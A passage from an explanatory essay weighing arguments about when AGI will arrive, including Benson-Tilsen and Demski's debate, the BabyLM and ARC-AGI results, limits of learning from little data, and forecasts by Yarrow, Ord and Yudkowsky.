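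The second step therefore fails as originally stated. How long AGI will take depends on how hard the ideas are and how much of the work people have already done, and we can't learn either from comparing computers with piles of steel. The revised version still works as a reply to a common argument for short timelines, that AGI could arrive at any time because the old obstacles have fallen. Benson-Tilsen calls this the "no blockers" intuition in *Views on when AGI comes*. He replies that a bridge doesn't carry weight merely because nothing stops it from doing so.

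Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, offered animal breeders as a counterexample. They get the results they want without understanding much biology, because living things tend to grow successfully unless something goes wrong. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among animals that evolution had already made very good. He would expect AGI considerably sooner if AI developers were recombining and altering digital copies of human brains, but they start from nothing comparable. Language models do start from an enormous body of human-written text, though, so it matters a great deal how much of human thinking that text preserves.

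He gives a similar reply to people who think AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory or self-play, the method AlphaGo used. Children and evolving animals also learn by competing and playing with one another, but in much richer ways than a program that plays Go against itself. So researchers can have one useful form of self-play without having, or soon getting, the form that produced human intelligence.

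Others argue that with so many people trying to build AGI, somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is partly true, but it is a prediction about future discoveries and gives no reason to think people already understand enough to build AGI. Anyone who uses this argument to support an early date still has to say how quickly the discoveries will come.

### The missing update

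The third step is that there is no strong evidence that researchers have the ideas AGI requires. Demski's main answer is that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person. Few people in 2015 expected that so soon, and it looks like strong evidence that researchers have found much of what intelligence requires.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people have drawn only one of two lessons from language models' ability to hold a conversation. They rightly concluded that the models are surprisingly general, but they should also have concluded that holding such a conversation takes less general intelligence than anyone thought. He calls the second lesson the "missing update". In an older example, many people thought a machine would need something like human thought to beat a grandmaster at chess, but programs did it largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

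Conversation misleads people about language models because it is good evidence of what other people understand. Someone who talks sensibly about category theory almost certainly has a feel for the mathematical objects, and could recognise them in a new setting or say what would change if the objects lacked some property. Benson-Tilsen argues that the same sentences from a language model do not support this inference, because developers trained the model to produce such sentences using far more examples than any person sees.

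The effect on a forecast can be large. Someone in 2015 might have thought that a machine with general intelligence would have a 90% chance of conversing fluently, and a machine without it only a 5% chance. Fluent conversation would then have a likelihood ratio of 18. If this person later saw fluent models fail at things that anyone with the same knowledge could do, they might raise the 5% figure to 60%. The ratio would fall to 1.5, making fluent conversation much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

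Demski accepts something like this. In 2016 he gave a 50% chance that deep learning could lead to AGI, and he had expected such fluent conversation to come with more real understanding. This is one reason he divides his forecast into a short scenario and a long one. In the short scenario there is no missing update, because fluency and understanding do belong together, but the understanding is still at an early stage, as with the first aeroplanes. In the long scenario Benson-Tilsen is right. But Demski also concluded from the same years that AI improves step by step, mostly through scaling, and does not seem to need once-a-century insights.

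The missing update weakens the evidence from language models but doesn't reverse it, and Benson-Tilsen agrees that these models should shorten people's forecasts somewhat. The argument also needs a limit, because if every achievement merely shows that the task was easier than people thought, no achievement could count as evidence. He has partly dealt with this by naming in advance some things he doesn't expect soon, including original mathematical concepts, insightful science and learning from much less data.

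In particular, he doubts that human text contains what a model would need to learn. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but, with few exceptions such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, say almost nothing about the false starts, half-formed combinations and abandoned attempts that led to them. Published mathematics therefore contains very little of the process of discovery. Although a large enough network could in principle carry out that process, training still has to find the settings that make it do so.

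Demski thought the disagreement might depend on whether models of the near future can represent the important parts of thinking, and whether their training will select for them. He expects that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions in its written reasoning, because familiar tactics will no longer be enough. Reinforcement learning gives this view some support, since a model learns from its own attempts, including the failures that mathematicians leave out. Whether it learns to form new concepts this way or only to use known ones more skilfully is an empirical question, and neither man had much evidence on it in 2025.

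### Originating an idea and copying it

Benson-Tilsen calls the ability he thinks is missing "originariness". A person has an idea in an originary way if it arose in their own thinking, rather than, for example, being copied from someone else. The idea does not have to be new to the world. A child who works out alone that adding two odd numbers always gives an even number has originated that idea, although people have known it for thousands of years. An idea can also be new and still be copied, as when a student reads about a theorem proved last week. By his account, all children originate most of their concepts, so the ability is not a rare form of genius.

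Creativity is hard to test for because the same sentence can come from copying or from original thought. An outsider can rule out copying only when an idea is new, and even then the system might have reached it by combining known ideas in a routine way. This makes it hard to dismiss Demski's worry about shifting definitions of creativity, since people can always call an innovation obvious once they have seen it. He compares the problem to the "god of the gaps", the habit of giving God credit for whatever science has not yet explained.

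Demski prefers to divide creativity into parts. Models can already combine learned concepts in new and useful ways to a limited extent, and he expects scaling to improve this significantly. He is less sure that they can form new concepts while working on an unfamiliar subject, and thinks progress there will come mostly from new methods. Benson-Tilsen also credits trained language models with a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. The two therefore disagree about how much of this ability models have and how soon it will grow, which is easier to answer than whether machines can "really" create.

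Their views of particular results were closer. A reader raised AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve had found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than any known method. Benson-Tilsen thought this was weak evidence about AGI, because a computer can get far in such problems by working through formal possibilities. Demski found AlphaEvolve unsurprising too, and did not think it settled how far language models could go.

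Another reader later asked whether AI's solutions to several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed Benson-Tilsen's mind. He said they had changed it very little and were hard to evaluate. He wrote that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting and go on to use. He had already named such concepts as a test in the dialogue, so this was not a new standard. But he added that even these might need less general intelligence than he supposes. If he can reinterpret a success on his own test, the test can't do much to address Demski's complaint.

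Aschieri draws this distinction in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?* even after the mathematical results of 2026. He agrees that the newest models have exhausted the available mathematics benchmarks, and credits them with "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts. But he asks whether they also have "synthetic" intelligence, which creates new concepts that are general and worthwhile in themselves. His position is close to Benson-Tilsen's, but he concedes that AI can do far more without that ability.

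### Which record of progress to use

Benson-Tilsen expects the missing ideas to be ones that most researchers never have and a very lucky researcher has once. Demski asked what this estimate was based on. In his experience, a programmer can often take an ordinary algorithm and find several improvements that together make it 10 or 100 times faster. He guesses that rocket engines are harder to improve, but that an engineer might still manage it several times in a career.

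He suggested that progress is easier in a field that nobody has thoroughly optimised, where related technologies keep improving, and where people can quickly see whether something works. He thinks AI capabilities research does well on these counts, although he agrees that better hardware alone would not be enough within a decade.

Demski also objected that Benson-Tilsen was excluding the most obvious comparison, progress in AI itself. One possible reply is that advances in linguistics don't make linguists more likely to solve old problems in physics. Demski argued that their chances would rise if many linguists became excited about physics and worked hard on it. The leading AI companies are openly trying to build AGI, so he wants a reason for treating their progress as irrelevant.

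Benson-Tilsen's reason is that, as far as he knows, the companies aren't working on the ideas that matter, so working three times faster on something else would bring AGI no closer. This may be true, but it assumes much of what he set out to show. Using the record of AI progress without adjustment has the opposite fault of assuming that rising scores measure progress towards AGI. The companies' past changes of method deserve some weight, though none was clearly as big as the ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

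### The dam and the carriage

Demski's comparison of AI progress to water rising behind a dam assumes that the water and the dam are measured in the same units, and that only the dam's height is uncertain. Anyone who could see the top would know how much further the water had to rise.

Benson-Tilsen's comparison has no such common measure. In it, the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two, then to four and to eight. Someone who extends the trend might expect a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. People later built far more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent several other technologies first, and adding horses didn't help them develop an engine.

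Demski broadly agrees with this account of technology. The history of vehicles even slightly supports his view, because their power kept rising although no single design could have sustained the whole trend. Somebody who had forecast more powerful vehicles would have been right without knowing how they would work. He thinks AI is similar, and that the choice of method matters less than the skill and computing power applied to it. In his view, genetic algorithms (which improve programs by mutation and selection) do about as well as deep learning when they get similar amounts of both.

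The two men can therefore agree that AI will keep improving and that some of the improvement will need new ideas. They disagree about whether the past rate of improvement can be used to predict when those ideas will arrive. Demski thinks it is a rough guide. Benson-Tilsen thinks that before anyone predicts a first bridge within "a few years", somebody should already have demonstrated its core elements on a small scale, and he does not accept the language models of 2025 as such a demonstration for AGI.

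### From ignorance to a number

Benson-Tilsen objected to how confident Demski was in giving 60% for the next five years. He wrote that he would still have disagreed with 15%, but wouldn't have found it so anomalous. In the comments he added that at around 25% he would start to expect that the two of them could find a specific disagreement behind the number. By Bayes' theorem, moving from 15% to 60% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.5, and he could not see where Demski had found such evidence.

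Demski admits that his forecast is unstable. His median date has tended to be decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and within ten years after conversations with Kokotajlo. That is as much a reason to doubt a confident 1% as a confident 60%.

Benson-Tilsen's own probabilities for AGI arriving soon are very low. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within roughly 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance over the following 45 years, with a median around 2075. In the dialogue he gave a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' current line of work would lead to AGI by 2030, and in a later comment he put the overall chance of AGI by then at about 0.5–1%.

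These figures go beyond what the five steps support. An uninformed forecast has to cover some period, and the steps don't determine its length. A forecast spread evenly over 100 years puts 5% on the next five years, while one spread over 20 years puts 25% on them. The 2023 forecast is also uneven, at between 0.2% and 1% a year at first and about 1% a year afterwards. Benson-Tilsen explains the difference by saying that people seem to lack some of the ideas at present. That is a positive claim, and it needs more support than the observation that nobody has shown the ideas to be complete.

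Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He supposes that critics are right and AGI needs a discovery as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a situation will probably last about as long as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the next such discovery has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a discovery as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the rule gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

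This is a good reply to the view that a missing idea puts AGI safely in the distant future. It is less effective against Benson-Tilsen, who expects several missing ideas, because the chance of a short wait falls quickly if they have to be found one after another. He would also question Alexander's view that the growing number of AI researchers should speed up discoveries. He thinks many of the new researchers are scaling up and varying existing methods, and think too much alike for their work to count as independent attempts.

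Benson-Tilsen makes the same objection to another of Shulman's arguments. Shulman points out that computing power for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so researchers are quickly working through the amounts that AGI might need. If one of those amounts is enough, they are unusually likely to reach it soon. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if every necessary input is growing, but he thinks original thought about intelligence has grown much less than computing power.

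He also asked why Demski's probability should be so concentrated before 2030. New methods can take longer than planned to work, and a discovery may need further discoveries before it is useful, so the forecast ought to spread into later years. Demski pointed to the slowdown he expects in the growth of computing power around 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress will slow, and AGI's absence will be some evidence that deep learning was not enough. This explains why the yearly chance of AGI might fall after 2030, but not why the chance before 2030 should be high.

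Not all forecasters who share Benson-Tilsen's doubts give probabilities as low as his. Thane Ruthenis wrote the pessimistic account of language models that Demski read before lowering his own estimate. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was more confident than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but he still gave about 20% to a group of outcomes in which they transform the world or cause a catastrophe. In 2026, Redwood Research raised its probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The two estimates are for different events, but moving from 20% to 30% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, while moving from Benson-Tilsen's 1% to 30% requires a ratio of more than 40.

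## The case that known limits of learning stand in the way

Benson-Tilsen believes AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, but he does not claim to know what they are. Other sceptics name abilities that they think current methods cannot supply, most often learning from little data, continuing to learn after training, and building a model of the physical world.

A named limit is easier to test, and so to refute, than an unnamed one. It rules out AGI by a given date only if current methods have the limit, AGI requires overcoming it, and nobody will overcome it in time. To defend a short timeline, a forecaster need only show that one of these claims is doubtful.

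### Learning from little data

Each training step changes a model's parameters only slightly, so a pattern usually has to appear many times in the training data before the model learns it. Developers train current language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), while a person hears perhaps 100 million by early adolescence. The model gets at least 10,000 times as many words, although it also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from them.

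The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns tied to their examples, while people learn general rules. In a 1999 experiment of his, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga", in which the first and last syllables match. The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and reacted differently depending on whether the sentences followed the same pattern.

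Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil write in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) that transformers need much more data than this and still struggle to apply rules to unfamiliar items. As a remedy in keeping with Marcus's diagnosis, they tried a transformer in which some components handle only the relations between words. After training on 10 million words, their best version scored 70.7% on a grammar test, compared with 68.2% for the best ordinary transformer. The weakness may be real, but this remedy reduced it only slightly.

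*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay by the Effective Altruism Forum user Yarrow, uses AlphaStar as its main example. This DeepMind program played the video game StarCraft II at the level of top human players after imitating human games and then practising against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Yarrow imagines a professional who plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which makes about 23 years of practice. That player would still learn more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did. But the player also brings everything learned outside the game, and AlphaStar had nothing comparable. A modern language model starts a new task with a great deal of general knowledge, so the figure does not apply to it.

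### What the BabyLM results show

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests data efficiency directly and persuaded Demski that it is not a fundamental barrier. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) cap training text at 100 million words for the main track and 10 million for a smaller one. The standard English collection is largely speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

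Since 2025 the organisers have also limited entrants to about ten passes through a full-sized collection. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that more passes had improved results the previous year, giving an advantage to teams with more computing power, and that no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

The best 100-million-word model that Brasoveanu and colleagues entered in 2026 ranked sixth of 55 when they wrote their paper. These are its scores on five of the nine measures, next to those of the organisers' baseline model:

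| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Baseline | Brasoveanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| COMPS | Apply a known property to a new concept | 50 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| EWoK | Use context and basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Entity tracking | Say what a box holds after several moves | About 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
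| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

These models learned a good deal of grammar from 100 million words, but very little about objects and actions. The 2025 results were similar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but worse than both Llama and people on a broader test of language understanding. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who also organise the challenge, concluded from its first round that models can learn robust rules of language from about as much text as a person's exposure to language, though not yet in the way people plausibly do.

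Demski and Benson-Tilsen draw opposite conclusions from such results because they use them to test different claims. Demski used to believe that transformers cannot represent human concepts and so must memorise many cases where a person learns one generalisation. Even GPT-2's level counts against that belief. Benson-Tilsen asks whether current methods come close to human learning, and GPT-2's level is far too low to show that they do. Both are right, so the results are good evidence against an absolute barrier but give little reason to expect the remaining gap to close soon.

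Demski's description of the results also needs a qualification. The "GPT-2" on the BabyLM leaderboard has GPT-2's design, but the organisers trained it from scratch on the same small collection of text as the entrants' models. A model that beats it hasn't necessarily matched the original GPT-2, which learned from about 40 gigabytes of web text. The comparison with Llama supports his claim better, but only for grammar.

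Demski had a second reason for optimism. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, so he suggested thinking of current ones as a parrot trained on the whole internet, whose failures might come from a small brain. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far size and computing power can go when data is scarce. They gave their models 200 million tokens and used stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. With it, error fell smoothly as the models grew, roughly as

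error = E + A / N<sup>α</sup>

where N is the number of parameters and E, A and α are constants fitted to the results. As N grows without limit, the second term disappears and the error approaches E, the best that size alone can achieve. When they also averaged the predictions of several models, an arrangement called an ensemble, the best achievable result matched what their baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to reach.

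In March 2026, Q Labs reported in *NanoGPT Slowrun* that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats regularisation and ensembles as among the best uses of extra computing power once text runs short, because simply repeating the text loses most of its value after about four passes.

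These are large gains for a few years' work, but a tenfold improvement leaves a gap of at least a thousandfold, and nobody knows whether further gains will come as easily. This limit has held up better than the other two. Researchers have worked on it openly since 2023, and their models still learn much less from 100 million words than a child does.

AI has become far more capable while still needing much more data than humans to learn, which makes it less clear that AGI requires human data efficiency. Companies can train models on more text than anyone could read, and reinforcement learning produces new practice material wherever a computer can check the answers. The limit matters most where text is scarce and a computer can't check the answers. Yarrow's examples include psychotherapy, which therapists rarely record, and private business negotiations.

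### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a high score on a familiar task shows skill and not intelligence, because a developer can train a system to do almost any task with enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. To measure it, he created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier solutions helps little.

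For several years the results supported him. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, even though developers had increased computing power enormously. Then at the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power.

Chollet's group released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models less than 5%. In February 2026 Google announced a score of about 85% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model.

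Chollet therefore seems to have been right that larger pretraining runs would not solve his puzzles. But a different training method raised the scores within months, so anyone who inferred that the solution was far away was wrong. Both sides can use this precedent, because several years of flat scores showed that something was missing but not how long it would take to find.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with small games that have no instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher for using fewer actions. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. A low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since designers choose tasks that current models fail. How quickly scores rise afterward is more informative. Models took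 about five years to do well on the first version and about one year on the second.

### Learning after training

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. The model can still use whatever a person gives it during a conversation, an ability called in-context learning, but this doesn't change its parameters. An employee, by contrast, gets better at a job over months by noticing mistakes and learning how colleagues like things done.

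In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he doubted that AGI was imminent mainly because language models do not learn from practice. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next. No instructions, however detailed, would produce a saxophonist, because the skill comes from practice.

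AlphaStar shows how this limit can matter in a contest. Some top players suspected that its results levelled off because there were so few opponents at the highest level that they met it repeatedly and learned to beat it. AlphaStar could not learn from them. Yarrow concludes that the program would have the advantage in a short match, but the human would have it over 100 games in a month. That is plausible, but it rests on the players' guess, and nobody ran the longer match.

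Benson-Tilsen says that a trained model's concepts are fixed, so there is some new analogy that people would understand and the model would not. He does not think more of the same training would help, because each new concept would still take too many examples. Demski agrees that a model can learn very little once training ends, but he expects in-context learning to keep improving as models handle longer texts. He suggested that a set of analogy problems, perhaps similar to ARC-AGI, could settle the matter. The later success of reasoning models on ARC-AGI-2 somewhat supports Demski's view, since they worked out unfamiliar rules with no change to their parameters.

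Current models can learn in context, such as from a conversation, only because they first learned much less efficiently from a vast amount of text. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models by prompting alone, with no further training on each task, but concluded that reliable in-context learning does not develop from so little text. They cite research by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. These components develop only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

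The obvious alternative is to keep training the model as it works. Networks trained this way tend to lose some of what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt to prevent this in a BabyLM model limited to 10 million words of training text. An automated research system called Qiushi Engine designed and ran the experiments. It continued training the model on selected relations between words and penalized changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text.

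Two runs with this method outperformed ordinary continued training. The better one raised the model's overall score from 42.02 to 42.25, the highest on that track's public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. The gain is small and the model is tiny, so the result is at most an early sign of progress. In other experiments, a model recovered its performance on familiar items but still couldn't apply what it had learned to new ones, which is close to the failure Benson-Tilsen predicts.

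Whether AGI requires overcoming this limit depends on how well substitutes work. A company can have an AI agent keep notes, search its past work and move to a newly trained model every few months. That may be enough for programming, where most of what a newcomer needs to know is in files, but it will probably work less well in jobs where the important knowledge is tacit. Some definitions of AGI include learning new skills on the job, and meeting them would almost necessarily mean overcoming the limit.

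### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things behave that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. He argues that text contains too little of the necessary information. By his estimate a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second:

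16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

The child has received about as much data through sight alone as there is in all the text used to train a large language model. But this calculation is a poor measure of useful information. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and children born blind also learn how objects behave.

In early 2022 LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said this is so obvious that no text explains it, and that therefore no language model, however large, would ever learn it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions correctly.

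His premise may have been nearly true, since few people write that sentence. But many sentences depend on the fact, such as descriptions of drinks spilling when somebody bumps a table, and a model that predicts them well has to represent it somehow. Demski mentions another such failure involving HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Early models did badly on it, but recent ones get almost everything right.

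The example refutes LeCun's claim about what text can teach, but not his wider view. Someone can correctly describe how a bicycle stays upright and still be unable to ride one. Marcus similarly objects that language models have recited the rules of chess perfectly and then made illegal moves.

The BabyLM scores fit LeCun's view to some extent. On the 10-million-word track, the two Qiushi Engine models and the eight leading entries from other teams scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on GlobalPIQA, where guessing gives 37.5. Models apparently need much less text to learn grammar than to learn physical common sense. However, larger models did learn to answer such questions, so these results suggest that models can learn about the physical world from text, but inefficiently.

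LeCun's own solution is for systems to learn from video, which is harder than learning from text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000. Even a small greyscale image, 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits, which is too many to assign each a probability. LeCun therefore trains systems to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, so that they can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

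His group at Meta released one such system, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory to pick up and move objects, succeeding 65–80% of the time. A child is far more competent, but this result is hard to reconcile with Yarrow's summary that AI cannot learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text.

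How much this limit matters also depends the most on how AGI is defined. A system that has to repair plumbing needs to overcome it, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical tasks, many of which need no more physical understanding than a model can get from text.

### Less than one chance in a thousand

Yarrow combines versions of all three limits into the most confident forecast in this debate. In November 2025 Yarrow gave AGI a chance "significantly less than" 1 in 1,000 of arriving before the end of 2032, and soon afterwards less than 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. The essay gives five reasons:

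- Continuing to scale reinforcement learning would take impossible amounts of electricity.
- AI cannot learn from video as it learns from text.
- Most human skills have left too little data to train on.
- Real skill means adapting to change from a few examples.
- Current models generalise so poorly that they had not produced one correct new idea in any field.

A 0.1% chance over seven years is about 0.014% a year. At a constant rate, it would take almost 5,000 years for AGI to become more likely than not. Yarrow doesn't expect this, and says only that the knowledge might come soon or take much longer than a century. But someone that uncertain about the date needs a special reason to rule out the next seven years almost completely.

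A single limit could justify such confidence only if all three claims about it were nearly certain. If each is 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%. In the other 14% of cases, the limit doesn't rule out AGI, though AGI might still not arrive for other reasons. To bring the 14% down to 0.1%, each claim would have to be about 99.97% likely.

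Several independent limits could make a stronger case than one. If five independent limits were each 80% likely to block AGI until 2033, the chance that none would is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%. But Yarrow's five reasons are far from independent. The third, fourth and fifth all depend on slow learning and weak generalisation, so one advance in learning from few examples would weaken all three.

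The first reason is the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that increasing reinforcement learning again by as large a factor as developers already have would take five times the world's yearly electricity supply and a million data centres. This is a strong objection to progress through more reinforcement learning, but it does not apply to better algorithms. Yarrow also admits to not having calculated how much computing power AGI would need.

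Yarrow writes in a footnote on video that the point is that "we have no idea when it will be solved", not that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely. This uncertainty justifies a wide forecast but cannot support a figure of 0.1%. The fifth reason failed within a year, when AI solved open problems in mathematics.

Yarrow also points out that the median expert expects AGI after 2045. This makes Yarrow's forecast look less unusual, but medians hide how much the forecasts differ for earlier dates. The researchers in the 2023 survey, whose median was 2047, also gave a 10% chance by 2027. That is at least 100 times Yarrow's figure, and for a date five years earlier than Yarrow's. A superforecaster who works for the Forecasting Research Institute commented below the essay that experts on its panel had given a 23% chance to a scenario in which AI rivals the best human minds by the end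 of 2030. The commenter's own figure was perhaps 2–3%. Yarrow replied that John F. Kennedy was more likely to turn out to be alive.

Expert opinion could be wrong by a large factor. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. But Benson-Tilsen, who shares many of Yarrow's doubts, wrote that the chance that the leading companies' current work will produce AGI by 2030 is "obviously >.1%".

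Patel called the lack of learning on the job a huge problem, but in the same essay he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He and Yarrow largely agree about what current systems cannot do. Their forecasts differ because Patel thinks researchers have a fair chance of solving the problem within seven years, while Yarrow thinks they have almost none.

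## The case for wide uncertainty and a shared burden

Some people think forecasts as far apart as Patel's and Yarrow's show that nobody knows enough to be confident about either an early or a late date.

### A known speed and an unknown distance

To predict when a car will arrive, we need to know its speed and how far it has to go. AGI forecasters have fairly good measurements of speed, such as the growth of computing power and the rise in test scores. They don't know the distance, because nobody has a working theory of general intelligence that explains what it consists of and how much of it current systems have.

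Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust forecasting evidence, and predictions of specific dates as the least robust. They also point out that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

Some AI methods have taken years to produce major results, and others have taken decades. Yarrow had written that a new kind of AI, even if somebody discovered it soon, would be extremely unlikely to reach AGI within seven years. One reader replied that large language models had gone from a paper or two in 2018 to solving new olympiad mathematics problems in 2025, which would have sounded absurd at the start. Yarrow answered that neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition about 41 years after the invention of backpropagation, the method for working out how to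 adjust each parameter. Neither example establishes whether the wait for AGI will be short or long.

The car analogy depends on the car being on the right road, which Benson-Tilsen doubts. If he is right, the leading companies' speed is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. That makes late dates more likely but doesn't rule out an early one, since someone else might find the right approach.

### Two conclusions from the same ignorance

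Benson-Tilsen's five steps also start from ignorance, but he concludes that nobody has grounds to favour early dates, whereas people who stress that the distance to AGI is unknown conclude that early dates can't be ruled out. A forecaster can accept both conclusions and give AGI a 15% chance within five years, a figure Benson-Tilsen said he wouldn't find anomalous.

Ignorance alone cannot produce a number, however. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will arrive within 100 years. If they treat every year as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within three years is 3%. They might instead say that they don't know even the rough size of the wait, and treat one to ten years as just as likely as ten to 100. The chance is then

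log 3 / log 100 ≈ 24%

If they also allow for waits as short as a tenth of a year and spread the probability the same way, the chance rises to 49%. All three people could call themselves uninformed.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among informed people should make everyone's forecast broad, because anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. Ord adds that the forecasters' own distributions are already broad. In the version of Kokotajlo's forecast that Ord discusses, 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on its arriving by then and about 10% on its taking more than 25 years.

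Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years.

His appeal to disagreement works best if the experts are about equally reliable. Todd's comparison gives some reason to trust company leaders more than other groups, but 18 months is too short a record to justify ignoring everyone else.

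### Why there may be no clear warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) challenges people who are confident that AGI is far away. He argues that no one can know AGI is decades away without knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, which people are unlikely to know until the work is nearly complete. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen later worked.

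His historical examples are inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

These cases are famous partly because the predictions failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. Yudkowsky accepts that other people said "decades" and were right. He argues that researchers who cannot see how to build something feel much the same whether it is 50 years away or two. If so, an expert's inability to see a path to AGI has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence for a late date.

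Yudkowsky once tested this kind of confidence at a conference, where a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then about 50–60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who knew what AI would be unable to do in ten years should already have had a list of things it would be unable to do in two.

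It is fair to apply the same test to people who are confident in a short timeline. Someone who expects AGI in three years should be able to say what AI will do in one year. Yudkowsky also writes that people can rarely make confident predictions about the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead. This counts against a confident forecast of AGI in three years as much as a confident forecast of AGI in 50.

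The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm because people would always be able to dispute the signs.

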